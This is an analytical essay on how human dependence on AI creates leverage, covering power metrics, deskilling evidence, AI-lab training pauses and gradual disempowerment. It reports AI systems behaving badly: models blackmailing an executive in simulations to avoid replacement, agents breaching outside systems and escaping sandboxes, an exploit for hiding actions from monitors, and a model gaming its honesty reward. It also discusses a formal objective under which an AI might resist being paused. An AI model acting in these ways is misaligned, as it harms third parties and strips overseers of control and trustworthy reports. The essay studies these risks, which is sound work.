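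One alternative is to measure what people can achieve and look for a decline. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed such a measure as an objective for an AI, so that the AI would try to increase human power. Their formula for one person is:

W(s) = log₂ of the sum over her possible goals g of V(s, g)^ζ

V(s, g) is the probability that an agent attains goal g if it tries to. An agent that can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. The suggested value of the exponent ζ (zeta) is 2. Squaring the probabilities favours reliability, so two certain options count for more than four that each work half the time.

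Measuring a user's capability-based power has an advantage over measuring her empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that a person with high capability-based power must also have high empowerment, but that the reverse does not hold. For example, an interface with 100 colour schemes gives its user 6.6 bits of empowerment, while one that reliably delivers any of four things she might want gives her only 2 bits. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore choose the interface with the colour schemes.

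They also simulated random environments and compared the two measures with a third, which captures how much a person's behaviour reveals about her goals. The scores were correlated, but the measures agreed on the best state only about half the time.

To apply Heitzig and Potham's formula to the two worlds, suppose the user has four possible goals and can attain any of them with the AI's help. If the AI withholds help in world 1, her substitute still gets her what she wants 90% of the time. If it withholds help in world 2, she gets the same result whatever she tries.

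| User's power, in bits | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI serves her | 2 | 2 |
| The AI withholds | 1.70 | 0 |
| The AI serves her, but the calculation includes a 10% chance that it withholds | 1.97 | 1.78 |

The two worlds have the same score as long as the AI serves her. Heitzig and Potham compute the probabilities from the policy the AI actually follows, so an AI that intends to keep serving calculates no loss of human power from becoming irreplaceable.

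In one experiment, a person in a small grid world could not reach her goal because of a locked door, and a robot that maximised her power learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. It did this in all five training runs, without knowing her goal. Suppose instead that the door would not stay open by itself. A robot that held it open for ever would give her the same measured power as one that wedged it open and left, but she would depend on the first robot every time she went through.

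Heitzig and Potham recognise this gap and suggest making the AI assume that, with some small probability, it will begin to act at random or even try to minimise human power. As the last row of the table shows, the AI then has a reason to prefer world 1, and so to help the user keep her substitute. But the difference between the worlds, 0.19 bits here, shrinks to about 0.02 if the assumed probability is 1%, so the strength of this incentive depends on what probability somebody chooses.

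Their equations contain another possible repair. To predict what a person will do, they assume that she expects the AI to take the worst action it has not ruled out by a binding commitment. This assumption gives the AI a reason to make commitments, and they use it only to predict her behaviour. If they also used it to measure her power, she would have 1.70 bits in world 1 and 0 in world 2, even while the AI served her. A binding promise to keep serving her would bring both scores back to 2, which is reasonable, since an AI that can't withhold its help can't threaten to do so.

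In a revised version of *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) consider a person who has y bits of power with the AI's help and x bits without it. The AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. It usually disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless y − x or the person's chance of pressing either button is too large.

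The difference y − x measures the user's dependence on the AI, which is 0.30 bits in world 1 and 2 bits in world 2. Dependence enters the calculation as the AI's reason to resist being switched off, and that reason grows stronger the more the user needs the AI. By the AI's calculation, resisting protects her power, but it also means she loses control of the one party that could exploit her dependence. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that an AI's refusal to be paused or destroyed is undesirable. They also leave for later research how one human can influence what others are able to attain, which would include the power of whoever controls the AI.

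Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave the same gap, since they also treat the AI's policy as given when they measure what the human can do. They propose monitoring a deployed system with two statistics from its logs: how often users who pursue a goal attain it, and how often they would attain it by chance. This could reveal that an AI had begun to serve its users badly. But a working system's logs record only what happens when it serves, so they would look the same in both worlds.

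*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* considers an AI that can only send messages. It requires that the AI's power be zero if its messages have no effect, and that a person's disempowerment be calculable as the gap between what she could initially attain and what she actually attains. This covers influence that involves no threat to withhold anything, such as bad advice that closes off her options. But if the advice is good, she attains at least as much as before, and the gap doesn't show whether she could still manage without it.

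### Measuring the loss itself

The table of the user's power contains a more direct measure, the difference between its first two rows. This is the withdrawal loss:

withdrawal loss = what she can attain with the AI − what she can attain without it, using her best alternative

Cook and her co-authors' vulnerability measure does the same subtraction for a whole network's earnings. Withdrawal loss, applied to the user, is 0.1 and 1.0, and calculating it doesn't require a list of the AI's actions or goals.

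The phrase "without it" can mean two things, however. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) distinguishes how each party would fare if they had never interacted from how it would fare if they now failed to agree. Suppose the user could do the work herself before she adopted the AI, and got a value of 0.7 from it. With the AI she gets 1.0, but after years of using it she has forgotten how to do the work and would get nothing on her own. She is 0.3 better off than if she had never used the AI, but she would lose 1.0 if it were withdrawn.

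The larger number sets the limit on what she would concede. If the AI demands 0.6, she is better off accepting, since she keeps 0.4 instead of nothing. But she had 0.7 before the AI arrived. Mohseni makes the general point that a peaceful agreement acceptable to both sides can still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met.

Mohseni's model also measures dependence in the other direction. Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and the AI produces κ (kappa) for every unit it gets. If it gives humans too little to keep their labour and infrastructure going, it produces only a fraction θ (theta) of that. An AI that doesn't care about humans gets κθ by keeping everything, or κ(1 − x) by giving humans a sufficient share x. It prefers to share only if:

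κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ

The largest share of output an AI will give humans doesn't depend on its capability, κ. Suppose humans need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as before the AI, and that this also sustains their work. An AI that would still have half its output without them will give them up to half, however capable it is. An AI that would still have 90% will give them at most a tenth, which is less than they need, even if it is no more capable than the first. This assumes that humans can't impose costs on the AI if bargaining fails.

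A measure of how much an AI can accomplish leaves out its dependence on people, which determines whether they can bargain with it. Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability, but does not derive this from the model. If the assumption is right, a capability score gives a rough warning that people are losing leverage. But if AI systems keep needing new kinds of human work, their capability could grow for a long time without making them independent.

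Withdrawal loss doesn't measure whether anyone or anything can cause the loss, which option-based measures help to show. An accountant who can't work without a calculator has a large withdrawal loss, but the calculator has no power over her because it can't choose to withhold its help. Leverage requires both a loss and somebody or something able to cause it. Counting actions is a reasonable way to check for that ability, so the single bit in the serve-or-withhold model is informative. It shows that the AI can withhold, but not what withholding is worth.

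The measure also has to account for other suppliers acting together. Losing all three American laboratories at once would harm the European insurer far more than the sum of the harms from losing each one alone. Withdrawal loss covers only one side of a relation, so an analyst has to compare it with what the AI, or the company that runs it, would lose.

### Leverage that nobody uses

An AI that always serves its users for free may, like the lenient lender, have power that it doesn't use. Empowerment can capture this power because it depends on what an agent could do. An AI in world 2 that never demands anything still scores 3.46 bits, provided that the model includes the demands and the user's willingness to meet them. But a measure of the user's power that follows the AI's actual policy shows no difference until that policy changes.

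It is less clear how to score leverage that the AI doesn't know it has. Turner and colleagues point out that some sequence of choices would lead you to buy a winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. So they also define a version of POWER that averages over what the agent can achieve with the policies it knows. If an AI has never learned that users in world 2 would make concessions, this version gives it the same score in both worlds, and its score in world 2 rises when it finds out.

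The version based on known policies is more useful for predicting what the AI will do next, but it is misleading for assessing how exposed the user is. The Es in the 1983 experiment came to use their advantage without knowing they had it, by taking the better of the offers they received. An AI trained to get good terms could come to use its leverage in the same way, without planning to exploit anybody.

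Turner has since warned, in a note on Stavrianos's post, against treating reward functions as goals, because in training a reward mostly changes how a system behaves and does not become what the system pursues. If he is right, an average over reward functions is a poor guide to what a trained AI will want. It can still describe what the AI's situation would allow, and any leverage the AI leaves unused is part of that situation.

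Measuring unused leverage is difficult because it requires predicting how people would respond to a demand that nobody has made. The most direct evidence comes from withdrawing the service. A company could switch off its AI system for a day and see which work stops, much as the suspension of Fable 5 showed that most customers could fall back on another model. A one-day test understates the loss if stocks or finished work carry people through the day, and overstates it if they would find a substitute within a month. It also shows only what people would lose, not how much they would concede to keep the service.

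## Dependence on AI systems: who gains leverage and what reduces it

A party gains leverage from dependence only when people value a service, they have no good substitute for it, and the party can withhold it and wants a concession. If the party wants no concession, it still has power but nobody feels it, as with the lenient lender.

| Condition | An AI system | Its developer | A government with authority over the developer |
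|---|---|---|---|
| People value the service | Yes | Yes | Yes, although others supply it |
| Substitutes are poor | Rarely, since users can turn to another model | For some customers and tasks | More often, since one order can cover several developers |
| It can withhold the service | It can refuse requests, but the developer can replace it | Yes | Yes, within the law |
| It wants concessions | Little evidence outside simulations | Yes, such as money and limits on use | Yes |

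An AI system currently has the least leverage of the three. In simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025, several models, including its own Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal an executive's affair if he went ahead with replacing them. Their leverage came from a secret rather than a service, so it was closer to coercion than to power based on dependence. In real incidents in 2026, Claude models got into outside computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) pointed to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were trying to pass a test and made no demands of anyone.

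A developer meets every condition except the lack of substitutes, because most customers have alternatives. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other in March 2026. The scale works like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek was 79 points behind Anthropic and would win about 39% of the time. But these votes compare single answers and don't account for switching costs.

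A government can cut off a model's users, as with Fable 5, and it can also decide who gets access at all. OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to partners that the US government had approved, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. A firm that has never used a model doesn't depend on it, but it may fall behind approved competitors, which gives it a reason to seek the government's favour.

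### How much people already rely on AI

Some of the clearest figures on AI use come from programming. According to Fortune (2026), a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions by American programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. These figures measure use rather than dependence. Two people may take a lift equally often, but the one going to the second floor could easily do without it and the one going to the fortieth could not.

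In August 2025, OpenAI accidentally ran something close to a withdrawal test when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model many people had been talking to for over a year, from ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many users complained that it was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI agreed to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Benchmarks would not have measured these users' loss, because they test how well a model solves problems and the users wanted a particular personality.

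Free users who wanted GPT-4o back now had to subscribe, so OpenAI gained from their attachment whether it meant to or not. But the users had leverage too, since OpenAI wanted their money and goodwill and they complained together. When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Most people had evidently found a substitute, though the figure understates how attached the remaining users were, because only subscribers could choose the model.

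### Do people lose their skills?

People's own ability to do a job is a substitute for an AI system, and they may lose it through lack of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for growths that could become cancer, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards.

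The study had no control group, so differences in the patients or the season might explain the drop. For example, if doctors tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have growths, the patients examined without it would have had fewer growths to find.

A Norwegian trial is better suited to studying the effects of withdrawal, because the researchers introduced the AI and then removed it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

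| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors. When they no longer had it, they performed no better or worse than they had at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Experienced doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they had little reason to rely on it.

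Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times the odds before it arrived, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside this range, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian result therefore makes a drop as large as the Polish one look unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one. The trial provides weaker evidence about inexperienced doctors, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was gone. All 13 doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so neither study shows what happens to people who learn a job with AI from their first day.

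### Laboratories that depend on their own models

AI laboratories probably depend on AI more than most of their customers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. This self-reported figure counts lines of code, which vary in value. A March poll of 130 of the company's research staff comes closer to measuring dependence. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Taken literally, this means they would lose three quarters of their output without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

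OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI therefore depends on its researchers as well as its agents, and people still set its research priorities.

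Human alternatives to AI are already becoming harder to find in some places. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers who were having trouble with experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their questions to AI agents, and one team stopped holding them. If the agents became unavailable, researchers would have to rebuild an arrangement that had worked a year earlier.

Both companies also use AI to check AI. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change. If Anthropic suspected a fault in Claude, it would partly rely on Claude to find it.

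### The cost of switching a system off

Dependence on an AI system can weaken control over it even if nobody uses that dependence as leverage, because it makes turning the system off more expensive. Suppose an insurer's agent does $10,000 worth of work a day, and engineers want to stop it for ten days to investigate a suspicious action. If staff can still handle most claims by hand, the pause costs $2,000 a day, or $20,000. If the staff have left or forgotten how, it costs the full $100,000.

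Suppose also that a fault would cost $1 million if nobody caught it. If staff can take over, the pause is worth its cost when the chance of a fault is above 2%, but if they can't, the chance has to be above 10%. An insurer that put the chance at 5% would therefore stop the agent if staff could take over and leave it running if they couldn't, even if the agent did nothing to resist or threaten anyone.

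The pauses at AI laboratories in 2026 offer some evidence of the expense and delay that such decisions cause. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Experts put the computing cost of the investigation alone at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

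OpenAI could use other models for part of the work. On August 7, it restricted its Astra model further because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%.

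Experiments on a weaker model keep the chips busy but may teach researchers less. Still, the ability to move work elsewhere made the restriction easier to impose. It also made the restriction less effective at slowing AI development overall, because researchers found other uses for the computing power.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This 11-day pause covered the company's own use of its frontier models as well as their training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI relied on AI agents to decide when it was safe to resume, having teams of them try to escape from their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws.

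Outside reviewers also had access. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

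Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It told Axios that it needed the time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In the spring, before the unauthorized actions, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features.

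These cases show that a laboratory can stop important work for days or weeks when it has a strong reason. They are weaker evidence that it could switch off a model that millions of people use, because both companies kept their customer products running. The suspension of Fable 5 came closer to that, but it involved a three-day-old model and a government order.

Competition also discourages a laboratory from stopping alone, because it can lose customers and its technical lead to rivals that continue. Anthropic argues that such a pause would change who is in front without giving society the time it needs to deliberate. A joint pause would prevent this, but each laboratory would need a way to check that the others had stopped.

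### When states and firms need people less

Emerson's equation also applies to the power people have over the institutions they work for. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* describes work as having run on "a gift economy of small favors", in which asking for help created a little debt between colleagues. Claude is faster and creates no debt. Each request that goes to Claude saves a colleague time but leaves that colleague with one fewer favor to call in.

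Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this idea to whole societies. They argue that people influence economies and states partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because these institutions can't work without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has reason to educate people, keep them reasonably content and avoid orders that its own forces would refuse. If AI systems can do this work, that reason weakens, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

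Suppose a government raises $1,200 billion a year, of which $960 billion comes from people's work and spending. A month-long general strike could cost it about $80 billion. If AI companies' profits come to supply most of the revenue, and people's work and spending supply only $240 billion, the same strike would cost it about $20 billion. The strikers would have a quarter of the leverage they had before, even though their numbers, grievance and legal rights hadn't changed.

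Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series named after the "resource curse" of countries that are rich in resources but neglect their people. They expect companies to stop hiring for entry-level jobs first and then to lay off increasingly senior staff. Once powerful people no longer profit from a skilled and healthy population, they lose an incentive to invest in one. On the Limitless Podcast, Drago stressed that the curse describes incentives and doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them.

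This is still a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of American national income has stayed at about 60% for more than a century, through many waves of automation. But they argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, while AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work. The forecast depends mainly on whether AI will do that work well enough and cheaply enough.

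### Votes, ownership and law

A government that doesn't need people's labour may still need their votes. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one, so democratic institutions can survive a change in where a state's money comes from. But Norway is a limited test, because most of its economy lies outside oil and still needs workers.

Enforcement is the harder problem. For Emerson, authority rests on a coalition that will back it, and an election result or court ruling has force only if officials, police and soldiers act on it. Today, a leader who wants to ignore a result needs thousands of them to go along. If AI systems do much of their work, the leader needs far fewer. Kulveit and colleagues therefore do not think that keeping democratic procedures is enough by itself.

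Owning shares in AI companies is another source of influence, since shareholders would receive income even without jobs. But many people own few or no shares, and owning assets doesn't secure influence forever. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

A government could instead tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. This would prevent a great deal of hardship, but in Emerson's terms it is closer to cost reduction than to a balancing operation. People would suffer less from their weak position without gaining any leverage. They would also depend on the state for their living while the state depended less on them, and both changes would increase its power over them. This does not make such payments a bad idea, but people would need some independent way to defend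 the payments.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in general for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while human influence declines. That assumption is open to doubt because chip factories, power grids and research laboratories need stable institutions and many skilled people. A society that neglected both might see its AI progress slow too. Such a slowdown would restore some of people's leverage, though possibly only after a lot of damage.

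### The balancing operations as remedies

Emerson's four operations suggest what the dependent side can do, whether it consists of users, firms or citizens.

Withdrawal means coming to want the service less. In May 2023, Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools after engineers entered confidential code into ChatGPT. It described the ban as temporary, until it could provide a secure way to use such tools, so its use fell much more than its desire for the service. A firm that gives up AI for longer may lose business to competitors that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition to wear down most attempts to limit AI's role, so they see these attempts mainly as ways to gain time.

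Finding new sources can mean keeping human skills in practice as well as adding a second supplier. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. A hospital or an insurer could similarly do some of its work without AI every month. This works only where people can do the job at a tolerable speed. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error in Anthropic's software, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. For work like that, the only realistic substitute is another developer's AI model, which protects the user from one developer but not from a government that controls both.

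Giving the stronger side status makes it want something that the weaker side supplies. A developer can try something similar with an AI system by training it to care about honesty and human approval. Anthropic tried to reward honesty when training Mythos Preview, but the model learned to pile on disclaimers to collect the reward. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training after finding this and other signs that the model was gaming its rewards. A system that has learned to look honest does not depend on people the way a captain who enjoys his teammates' admiration depends on them.

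A coalition lets members of the weaker side act together. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike against the Hollywood studios for 148 days. The resulting contract lets writers choose whether to use AI and stops studios from using AI-written material to reduce a writer's credit. The writers won these terms while the studios still needed their work. A strike would put less pressure on studios that could produce good scripts without writers. Workers whom AI could replace do better to negotiate before it improves.

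Firms have also formed groups for purposes other than bargaining. After the Hugging Face attack, more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft, Samsung and the Linux Foundation, joined an alliance initiated by Nvidia to write security standards for AI agents, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Shared standards could make it easier to change suppliers, but several members are large suppliers, and the alliance doesn't negotiate prices or access for customers.

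Governments can do more than private groups. For example, they can reserve certain decisions for people or tax AI revenue to subsidise human work. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more such rules cost, the harder companies will try to evade them. Countries that refuse to adopt the rules might also end up with the strongest economies, so an agreement would have to include the countries with the most to gain from staying out.
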